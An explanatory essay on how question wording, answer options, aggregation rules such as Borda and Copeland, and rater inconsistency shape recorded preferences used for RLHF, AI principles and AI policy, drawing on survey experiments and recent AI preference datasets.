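# How question wording and measurement design can manipulate the preferences recorded for collective decisions about AI

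## What happens between a person's values and a collective decision about AI?

Companies that build AI models, academic researchers and public bodies ask people how AI systems should behave. They collect the answers as clicks, rankings, ratings and typed remarks, and combine them into one result, such as a trained model, a set of rules or a policy recommendation. Each stored answer is a *recorded preference*. It can differ from what the person values because it also depends on the *instrument*: the instructions, the question, the answer options and their order, the screen on which they appear, and the rules for coding replies. Whoever designs the instrument, called the *question-setter*, can change the collective result by changing the instrument, even if every participant's values stay the same.

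One question for collective decision is whether an AI assistant should give its own view on a contested political matter, and developers already have working answers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the traits the company rewards when it trains its Claude models include discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. Writing for a Taiwanese news site, 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reported that this version keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one they would like. The public might not choose the same rule, and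 finding out requires a measuring instrument such as a survey.

### Where the records go

The most technical use of recorded preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see a user's prompt with two or more responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each response, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that such ratings may matter less as developers turn to tasks a computer can check, but note that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on human preferences.

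Recorded preferences also shape written principles for AI. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to value-laden prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model that applied OpenAI's Model Spec, and political content was one area where disagreements clustered. OpenAI then changed parts of the Spec where the participants' rankings departed from it. Anthropic researchers went further in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a process of choosing a population, collecting principles from it and training a model on them.

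AI policy is the third use of recorded preferences. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence in June 2023 about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public. The headline finding was that people want regulation. That may well be true, but the sentence made safety the topic before anyone answered.

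### Five steps

Survey researchers use a framework called *total survey error* to identify where a measurement can go wrong. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) traces the measurement side of this framework from defining what to measure, through writing questions and collecting responses, to processing the data. A collective decision needs one more step, in which somebody combines many records into one result.

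The first step is choosing the *construct*, the thing that the question-setter means to measure. For the political question, it might be whether people want to hear an assistant's opinion, whether they would trust an assistant that gave one, or whether they think a given response is biased. Anthropic made a similar choice when it tested AI models, rather than people, for political bias, using an AI model as the grader. It scored the models separately on even-handedness, on acknowledging opposing views, and on refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 scored almost the same on even-handedness, at 95% and 96%, but they acknowledged opposing views in 46% and 34% of responses. A reader who wants to know which model is less biased would therefore find a near tie on the first measure and a clear lead for Claude on the second. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

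*Validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures its construct, and *reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same answer. A measure can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate this with the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will give consistent ratings, but if the developer meant "emotionally supportive", those ratings measure the wrong thing.

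The next step is the instrument that records people's preferences, and its plainest design choice is wording. In an invented example, a question-setter asks 100 people whether developers should *forbid* assistants to give their own view on contested political matters. 46 say yes and 54 say no, so a majority opposes the ban. If the question-setter had instead asked whether developers should *allow* it, 42 of the same people would have said yes and 58 no, so a majority would have opposed permission. The outcome depends on the twelve people who reject both the ban and the permission. The choice of verb is a *frame*, a feature of presentation that can change an answer without changing the substance of the choice. Economists who study surveys have known about the general problem for decades. According to the University of Stirling's *AI-megeddon*, a short post that treats human feedback for AI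 as a kind of survey, stated preferences react to superficial changes in a question and too little to substantive ones.

Whoever sets the questions also sets the *agenda*, meaning the options or statements participants see and their order. Participants in the OpenAI study saw prompts that the company had selected, each with four responses. OpenAI had generated three of these to cover different realistic opinions on the best answer, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants never read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI lists as a limitation that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

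When people answer, the format determines which part of their view is recorded. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes two kinds of record that PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, holds for the same people. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of general attributes, such as giving factual and informative responses, and they also rated actual responses in conversation. Someone might rate a general principle as important and then give a high rating to a response that breaks it. The question-setter decides which record should count, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that different types of input may lead to differently aligned systems. Leaving out a "no opinion" option is also a choice, since people who have no view must then produce one.

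Cleaning and coding can change the preferences a study records. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) documents both steps in unusual detail for OpenAI's study, in which participants also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could write their own. Language-model classifiers removed participants' criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory. One example of a contradiction was "be neutral and take a position on one side". This is contradictory if read literally, but it may be a clumsy way of asking the assistant to set out both sides fairly and then say what it thinks, which is a coherent answer to the political question.

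About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The team then made a distilled version, which merges similar criteria and keeps at most four compatible ones per prompt. One prompt asks whether universal basic income would help the US economy. In the full record, one criterion for this prompt is that the response should cover positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion". Another is that it should leave the conclusion to the user, and a third is that it should be neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. All three had positive average ratings. In the distilled version, the response should leave the conclusion to the user.

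The distilled list probably follows the dominant view, since participants on average rated a clear, one-sided stance negatively. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often does, and they published the full record beside it. In a follow-up test on 140 prompts, the two versions also produced the same ordering of paired responses about 90% of the time. But someone with only the distilled list could not tell that some participants wanted the assistant to reach a conclusion.

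### The aggregation rule

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many recorded preferences into one collective result. Majority vote is a familiar example. With three or more options, there are many other rules, and they can produce different results from the same recorded preferences.

Suppose the 100 people in the invented example rank three responses to a political question. The 54 who would let the assistant speak put its own view first, a balanced account second and a refusal last. The other 46 put the balanced account first, the refusal second and the assistant's own view last. The table shows the percentage who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

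| Response | Over own view | Over balanced account | Over refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | – | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Balanced account | 46 | – | 100 | 73 |
| Refusal | 46 | 0 | – | 23 |

The *Copeland rule* ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Own view comes first because it wins both of its contests. The *Borda rule* ranks responses by the average in the last column, which puts the balanced account first by a wide margin. AI developers use both rules in training, mostly without naming them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proof that standard reward learning orders responses by their Borda scores, under the idealised conditions of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. If developers first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's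 choice, as many do, the result is the Copeland order instead.

Which options are listed also affects the result. Nobody in the example ranks the refusal first, but if the question-setter leaves it out, only the 54 to 46 contest remains, and "own view" then wins under the Borda rule too.

RLHF can then magnify a small difference. In the usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their rewards *r*:

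P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With only two responses, a 54 to 46 split in favour of A gives A a reward 0.16 above B's. Training multiplies the model's original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(β × gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's and β is a number the developer sets. A higher β pushes the model harder towards high rewards. At a β of 10, chosen here for illustration, the 54 to 46 split makes A about five times as likely relative to B as before. If different wording in the raters' instructions moves twelve people from A to B, the split becomes 42 to 58, the gap becomes −0.32, and A becomes about 25 times less likely relative to B than before training. The formula describes an idealised optimum that real training only approaches, but Halpern and colleagues make the same general point that errors that look minor when developers fit the reward can grow when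 they optimise the model against it.

### Error, bias, manipulation and strategic voting

Some records are wrong by accident because people misread a question, click the wrong box or lose patience. This *random error* tends to cancel out. If twelve inattentive people choose the wrong side by mistake, six in each direction, the result is still 54 to 46. Asking more people makes the remaining effect smaller.

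*Systematic bias* pushes answers in the same direction each time. In the example, all twelve people switch from letting the assistant speak to stopping it, and asking 100,000 people the same question would switch about 12,000. A larger sample only makes the question-setter more confident in a figure that depends on which verb the question uses. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point against the common hope that flaws in rating data average out at scale.

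The standard way to detect such an effect is a *split-ballot experiment*, which gives randomly assigned groups different versions of a question, so that any difference in answers beyond chance is due to the version. The groups must be large. With 50 people per version, a 12-point difference is barely larger than the roughly 10 points that chance alone typically produces. With 1,000 per version, chance typically produces about two points. Even a large experiment shows only that the wording matters, not which wording is right.

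A question-setter may bias a result unintentionally, for example by copying "forbid" from an old questionnaire without thinking of the alternative. *Manipulation* by the question-setter is deliberate. For example, someone tries both wordings on a small group, sees which one produces the wanted majority, and uses it as if it were the obvious way to ask. The data would be identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of how the question-setter chose the wording, such as drafts, pilot results and stated reasons. This is one reason to keep those records. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper on digital participation, asks organisers to document each step so that they can show that an outcome does not stem from arbitrariness or manipulation.

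Defining manipulation more simply, as moving the result away from what people really want, may not work because the twelve may have no answer that is independent of the wording. In that case, neither 54 nor 42 is the true figure. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue similarly that some representations of a whole population's collective will are more reasonable than others, but that none exists apart from a procedure for finding it. If they are right, a charge of manipulation has to be based on the question-setter's conduct, because there may be no correct number to compare the result with.

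*Strategic voting* is a different problem because the participant does the misreporting. Under the Borda rule, the balanced account wins among the three responses if everyone answers sincerely. The 54 people who prefer the assistant's own view can change that by falsely ranking the balanced account last. The average scores become 54 for own view, 50 for the refusal and 46 for the balanced account, so own view wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when three or more outcomes can win, every voting rule that involves no chance and does not simply follow one person's ranking will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting. A rule that removed every reason to misreport would still leave the effect of wording on the twelve people who reject both the ban and the permission, because they already answer sincerely each time.

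## How do wording, order and answer options change what people say?

Changing one verb can reverse a survey result even when people answer sincerely, so the cause must lie between reading the question and giving the answer. In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski split that process into four steps. A person works out what the question means, recalls relevant facts and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and fits the judgement to the answers on offer. People skip steps or go back over them, but the division still helps to separate different causes of the same result. A 12-point shift between two groups, for example, could mean that they understood the question differently, or that they held the same opinions but chose different answers.

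### Understanding the question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 participants read that one programme would save 200 people, and that the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 participants read the same choice described in deaths, with 400 people dying under one programme, and the other having a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

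Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to how people judge risk, which they avoid when outcomes look like gains and accept when outcomes look like losses. Another explanation is that people understand the two versions differently. "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400, which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson made the same change and still found the effect, so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain it.

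Earlier questions can also change what a later one seems to mean. In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. 61% said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Perhaps people assumed the second question wouldn't repeat the first, and so took it to exclude defects. Or not wanting more children may have looked like a weaker reason next to a serious defect.

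Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, reran the experiment in 12 countries. Support fell by about 10 points in a Gallup sample of Americans and by about 20 in two German samples, but did not fall in Japan. Both explanations require people to see a defect as a much stronger reason than the other. Danes and Norwegians made little distinction between the two cases when each question came first, yet their support still fell by about 10 points. Stark and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the drop there, and perhaps in other countries too.

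### What comes to mind

John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have no finished opinion on most issues and answer from whichever *considerations* (reasons to lean one way or the other) happen to be in mind at the time.

A small calculation shows how much an earlier question can change someone's answer. Suppose a person holds ten considerations about whether an AI assistant should give its own view on contested political matters, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and the person sides with the majority of them. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two favourable considerations, so the person says yes 67% of the time. Now suppose an earlier question about AI companies swaying elections guarantees that one objection is among the three. The person then says yes only if both of the others are favourable,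 which happens in 15 of 36 cases, or 42%. If the earlier question instead guarantees a favourable consideration, the figure is 83%, even though the person holds the same ten considerations.

In the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, the senior civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby demonstrates this method to a colleague by using two series of leading questions to get opposite poll results on national service. In February 2024, the polling company Ipsos tested both series on samples of 1,079 UK adults each. Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024) reports the results.

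Ipsos asked one sample about youth unemployment, teenage crime, discipline in schools, and whether young people would welcome authority and leadership. It then asked whether respondents would be in favour of reintroducing national service, and 45% said they would while 38% said they would not. Ipsos asked the other sample about the danger of war, the growth of armaments, the danger of giving young people guns and "teaching them how to kill", and whether it is wrong to force people to take up arms. When then asked whether they would oppose reintroducing national service, 48% said they would and 34% said they would not. In both samples 17% did not know.

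The table treats "no, I would not oppose it" as support. It gives percentages and leaves out the don't-knows.

| Age | Support, after crime and discipline | Oppose, after crime and discipline | Support, after war and guns | Oppose, after war and guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 37 | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| 35–54 | 42 | 39 | 32 | 52 |
| 55–75 | 54 | 33 | 48 | 36 |
| All | 45 | 38 | 34 | 48 |

In both samples, the youngest group leaned against national service and the oldest leaned towards it. Only the middle group changed sides, and the overall result changed with it.

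An 11-point difference in support is far more than chance would produce with samples of this size. But the final question also changed, from "in favour of" to "oppose", so the difference does not measure the effect of the earlier questions alone. Some people tend to say yes to whatever they hear, which would push the two results apart even without the earlier questions. No group received the final question by itself. Ipsos stresses in *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* that it would never run a serious poll on such a topic this way.

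A single word can also bring a consideration to mind. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked whether someone should be allowed to speak publicly against churches and religion, and 65.8% of Americans said yes. When they asked whether the speaker should be allowed "the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. They found it only where people attach particular importance to freedom. This fits Zaller's account, since the word can only call up a consideration that people already hold. So a question-setter who tests a wording in one country cannot assume that it is harmless in another.

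### Forming a judgement

In 1948, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among those who had first answered whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who have demanded access for their own side feel bound by a norm of even-handedness to grant it to the other.

Survey researchers found the same pattern in 1947 with political donations. Support for allowing businesses to contribute to campaigns rose from about 14% to 24% when the question followed one about labour unions, while support for union contributions fell from 23% to 16% when that question followed the one about businesses. The norm can only change answers if people begin by favouring one side. When Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment, support for business contributions rose by four to six points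 in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people initially preferred the unions. In Denmark and Taiwan, people initially preferred businesses, and support for union contributions rose by about five points when that question came second. Germans, Norwegians and Swedes had no clear favourite, and order made no significant difference.

It isn't obvious which answers to call distorted. Someone who remembers a principle of fairness only at the second question may have given a better-considered answer there. A survey designer could defend asking the paired question first to get considered views, or leaving it out to get the views people already hold.

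Asking for a judgement in a different form can reverse it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles. In a typical pair, one gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer gamble when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked what each was worth. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

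If people simply looked up a stored preference, both methods should have retrieved the same one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, whereas choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concluded more broadly that people often build a preference while answering, and that the method of asking helps shape it. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. This goes further than Zaller's account, because the question affects how heavily each consideration counts as well as which ones come to mind.

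Surveys that put a value on nature show a related problem. Economists have used them to price environmental damage, including the wildlife lost in the Exxon Valdez oil spill, as the University of Stirling post recounts. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People were probably expressing concern about birds in general and then choosing a dollar figure that seemed to fit. That concern may be genuine, but a policymaker who divided the average answer by the number of birds would get a value per bird about 90 times higher from the 2,000-bird version than from the 200,000-bird version.

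The preferences people construct when asked are not necessarily arbitrary. Almost everyone will prefer $100 to $10 however the question is worded. People have the most room to construct a preference when the choice is unfamiliar and the options' advantages are hard to compare, as when someone must weigh an assistant's frankness against its neutrality.

### Fitting the judgement to the options

The difference between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions seems to arise mostly at this last step. In 1941, Donald Rugg compared the two verbs in questions about public speeches against democracy. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% said that the United States should forbid such speeches, but 75% said that it should not allow them. If the two samples were alike, about 21% of people would neither forbid the speeches nor allow them, like the twelve people in the invented example. Schuman and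 Presser found the gap again in split-ballot experiments in the 1970s, although by then far fewer Americans wanted to stop the speeches under either wording. Silber and colleagues note that a later project reproduced the gap in all 36 attempts across ten countries.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports that the "forbid" and "allow" questions are equally valid, and that respondents hold similar attitudes but translate them into different answers. The leading hypothesis is that people with moderate opinions find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme, so they say no to either. This is fairly reassuring for research on attitudes, but less so for a collective decision, because someone has to turn the percentage of yeses into a rule.

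A different tendency, *acquiescence* or agreement bias, leads people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 60% did. They asked another group about the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. Since the groups were random, at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both statements. A question-setter could therefore report a clear majority for either side by choosing which statement to use.

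In 1991 Jon Krosnick explained several such habits as *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. Answering well takes effort, and people try less hard when the question is difficult, they are tired or they do not much care. They agree with whatever statement they are given, give every item in a list the same rating, or choose the first acceptable option on a screen. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, they tend to choose one of the last. People who compare AI outputs for hours have the same reasons to satisfice.

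### Don't know, or somewhere in the middle

Some survey answers reflect no opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. When the question offered no easy way to decline, about a third gave an opinion. Philip Converse had described the wider problem in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected by chance. He concluded that many of the answers were *non-attitudes*, recorded from people who had no view.

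Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions produce unstable answers even from people with stable views. Another possibility, from Zaller's account, is that people have real reasons on both sides and think of different ones each time they are asked. The remedies differ, because people with no view need a way to decline, people facing a vague question need a clearer one, and people with mixed feelings need room to express them.

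Offering a "don't know" option lets people without an opinion say so, but it can also hide the views of people who have one. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, explicitly asking whether people had an opinion typically moved around a fifth of the sample into "don't know". Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that answers were no less consistent over time when the option was missing, which suggests that it also attracts people who have a view but would rather not work it out.

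A middle option usually attracts another 10 to 20% of the sample, according to the same experiments, and draws roughly equal proportions from both sides. In the invented example of 54 people for letting the assistant speak and 46 against, if a fifth of each side moved to "it depends", the split would be about 43 to 37, with 20 in the middle. More people would still be for letting the assistant speak than against, but they would no longer be a majority, so the proposal would fail if the decision required one.

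### Two figures for rejoining the European Union

The most popular option can lose its majority in the same way when the middle positions are real policies. In November 2026, the former pollster Peter Kellner compared two findings about British opinion in *How polls about Brexit set traps for the unwary*. In a poll commissioned by Lord Ashcroft, 53% said they would vote to rejoin the European Union in a new referendum. In a survey that offered four options, 36% chose rejoining.

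The lower figure, 36%, comes from Opinium's *Voting intention* (2026), a survey of 2,050 adults in August. What UK Thinks' *Should Britain rejoin the EU, remain outside but negotiate a closer relationship* lists the answer options. People could choose to rejoin, or to stay outside with a closer relationship, the present one or a more distant one. Of those surveyed, 24% chose the closer relationship. If about 17 of those 24 points went to rejoining when that option wasn't offered, 36% would become 53%. This arithmetic is rough because the polls come from different firms and months, but it shows that both figures can describe the same public.

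Kellner points out that the 24% can be counted in two ways. They form a 54% majority against rejoining when combined with the others who would stay outside, and a 60% majority for closer ties when combined with those who would rejoin. Neither poll is wrong, but the two-way figure is the better guide to a referendum with two options, while the four-way figure is more useful to a government deciding what to negotiate. It would be a mistake to quote 36% as the share who would vote to rejoin, or 53% as the share whose first choice is rejoining.

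Which options a survey lists can matter more than how many it lists. UK in Changing Europe's *Ten Years On* (2026) reports voters' views on a different list of four: a customs union, a Swiss-style deal, membership of the single market, and rejoining. Rejoining was the clear favourite. That list splits the closer relationship into three technical arrangements and leaves out the status quo. YouGov asks about each policy separately, so people can support several. Asked this way, 59% support rejoining and 32% oppose it, but separate YouGov research found more opposition than support if Britain could not keep its former opt-outs.

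When pollsters repeat a question unchanged, its wording and answer options still affect the level of support they record, but cannot explain a change in that level. Using the same list of options each time, Opinium found that support for rejoining rose from 30% in February 2021 to 36% in May 2026.

### Ratings or a budget of votes

None of these questions distinguishes a mild preference from a passionate one. The most common remedy is a *Likert scale*, on which people might mark how strongly they favour or oppose a proposal from −3 to 3. But someone can strongly favour everything, and then we can't tell from their answers what they would give up.

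In *quadratic voting*, each participant gets a fixed budget of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals, so a strong answer on one leaves fewer credits for the others. Casting *n* votes on one proposal takes *n*² credits. The first vote takes 1 credit, the second another 3 and the tenth another 19. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a single proposal, or three on each of ten proposals with 10 credits left over.

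The rising price is meant to make votes proportional to how much people care. Suppose the value a person gets from each vote on a proposal is proportional to the proposal's importance to them. They do best to buy votes until the cost of one more, divided by the proposal's importance, is the same for every proposal. Because that cost rises in step with the number of votes, their votes end up proportional to importance. If they care about only two proposals, in the ratio 4 to 3, they buy eight votes on the first and six on the second, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. At a flat price, they would spend all their credits on the more important proposal.

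The method still measures only how much a person cares about one proposal relative to the other. Someone who cares intensely about both will cast the same votes as someone who cares mildly about both, if the ratio is the same. Adding up their votes gives the two people equal weight. That may be fair, but a question-setter who chooses this format also chooses a principle of fairness.

Cavaillé, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Say?*, tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. In October 2018 they randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to one of four instruments, two based on Likert scales and two on quadratic voting. Everyone gave opinions on the same ten policies, including gun control and a border wall. Participants then decided whether to donate part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. The researchers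 also had official records of who had voted in the 2016 presidential election.

Answers from quadratic voting predicted donations better than answers from Likert scales did, but the Likert answers were better at predicting turnout. A donation requires giving something up, so a format built on trade-offs might be expected to predict it well. On this evidence, neither format is more accurate in general. More people dropped out or left gaps with quadratic voting (16%) than with Likert scales (9%). Cavaillé and colleagues say that the explanatory video or technical delays may account for some of this. They found no link between dropping out and education, and only a small one with age, but any format that drives people away can change the result by changing who is left.

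### When wording matters less

Some answers hardly change with the wording. Kellner compares two polls on Britain's relations with the EU, one for a pro-European campaign and one for a pro-Brexit campaign. The polls introduced a deal on food standards differently but got similar results. Their results on regulation in general differed sharply. People favoured following the same rules as the EU by a large margin and rejected "less power for the UK" over its laws by an even larger one, although the two may amount to the same thing in practice. People could judge a specific proposal when asked about food, but on the general questions they had to choose between harmony and control.

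There is limited evidence that strong opinions or a good education protect people from these effects. Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that people who held their attitudes with more intensity or certainty were less drawn to a middle option, but were generally no more resistant to other changes of wording. Stark and colleagues found that education made no difference to either of the two order effects they studied.

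Comparisons between groups often hold even when a change of wording shifts the percentages. Stark and colleagues found strong support for this idea, which survey researchers call the *form-resistant correlation* hypothesis. The national service polls fit it too, since older people were more supportive than younger people after either series of questions. A researcher studying age differences could therefore use either version, but the choice of version would matter to someone deciding whether to bring national service back.

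Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), concluded that ballot wording matters less when a vigorous campaign gives voters other information to go on. They showed survey participants different descriptions of the same ballot measures. The descriptions changed how many people supported a measure, but much less among participants who also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Few people have heard a campaign about whether an AI assistant should state political opinions, so answers to that question are probably more sensitive to wording.

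A campaign can shift people's answers as well as steady them. Persuasion UK's *How solid is opinion shift on Brexit and Rejoin?* (2026) puts support for rejoining the EU at around 64 to 36 in most headline polls. In experiments that exposed people to trade-offs and hostile arguments, it averaged about 52 to 48. Any commitment to adopt the euro lowered support by 7 to 8 points, and attacks on payments to the EU budget lowered it by about 9. The lower figure may predict a referendum better, but it also depends on which arguments the researchers chose to show.

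## Do these effects appear in the ratings used to train AI models?

People who rate AI models' output decide whether a response is harmful, biased or too cautious, and these judgements resemble the survey questions whose answers change most with wording and design. Ratings might still be less susceptible than survey answers, because raters have actual text to judge and sometimes one response is plainly better than another. Some researchers have searched existing training data for raters who contradict themselves. Others have given random groups of raters different questions or screens and then trained models on each version of the data.

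### Raters who contradict themselves

The first approach needs data in which one person has scored nearly the same thing twice. Most RLHF datasets lack this because developers rarely ask a rater to repeat an item. Ghafouri and colleagues found two suitable datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM's rated conversations happened to include some repeated short exchanges. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

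The researchers matched items using a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 for similarity in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice, on a scale where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores.

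By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This median can be so much higher than the overall 19.9% if a few raters with many pairs were mostly consistent.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because some of the published figures conflict. The reported average difference over all PRISM pairs is 23.7 points, although four-fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15. Both can be right only if the remaining fifth differ by at least 58 points on average, yet the 44 exact repeats in that fifth average 35. In PluriHarms, a later breakdown lists about 255 pairs that differ by 16 to 30 points, more than the 240 reported to differ by 15 or more.

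The 35.7% also includes differences that seem reasonable. All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is a request for students' grades and the second is a request for their personal details. A rater who scores the second prompt 20 points higher counts as inconsistent in the overall figure.

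The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test of the effect of wording. Across the 281 observations on these pairs, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, both versions asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's power by manipulating its boron while overriding the safety systems, and one rater gave the first version 100 and the second 0.

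Even this falls short of a split-ballot experiment, because nobody assigned the wordings at random and there were only three pairs. People may well score an identical prompt differently the second time they see it, and there is no baseline for how often they do, so the 16.7% combines the effect of wording with ordinary inconsistency. The researchers also ran a small survey with lightly reworded prompts, in which about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content, but they say it was not a controlled experiment either.

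### Four explanations for an unstable score

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. Two are the non-attitudes and constructed preferences familiar from surveys. A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the process, such as a rater not reading the response. A *genuine preference* reflects a real attitude, though perhaps not yet a settled one. A developer should discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, repair the instrument or screen raters where there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

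They applied this scheme to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM, where the same person had scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
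| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The Kanye West case is an example of an effect described in the previous section. A neutral reply can look balanced or evasive, and its score depends on which of these comes to the rater's mind.

The counts are less reliable than the examples. All 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, and the researchers offer this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they had already decided that a greeting gives nobody a plausible basis for a preference, so these cases probably could not have been classified any other way. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme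 non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. They also chose the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the finding that 57% were non-attitudes does not apply to PRISM ratings as a whole.

The greeting may have a simpler explanation. PRISM showed participants up to four models' responses side by side at the start of a conversation. A bland hello could score 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three better ones. In that case, the rater had a real view of how the responses compared, but the dataset recorded it as a rating of one response alone.

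### Removing the inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave prompts harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

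The scale could produce part of this pattern. Harsh raters' scores bunch near the top, where two scores have little room to differ, and someone who gives every prompt 100 is never inconsistent. A consistency filter may therefore keep some raters because they are harsh. The 18.6% should also be compared with the result of removing the same number of raters at random, because close votes can flip whenever a panel shrinks.

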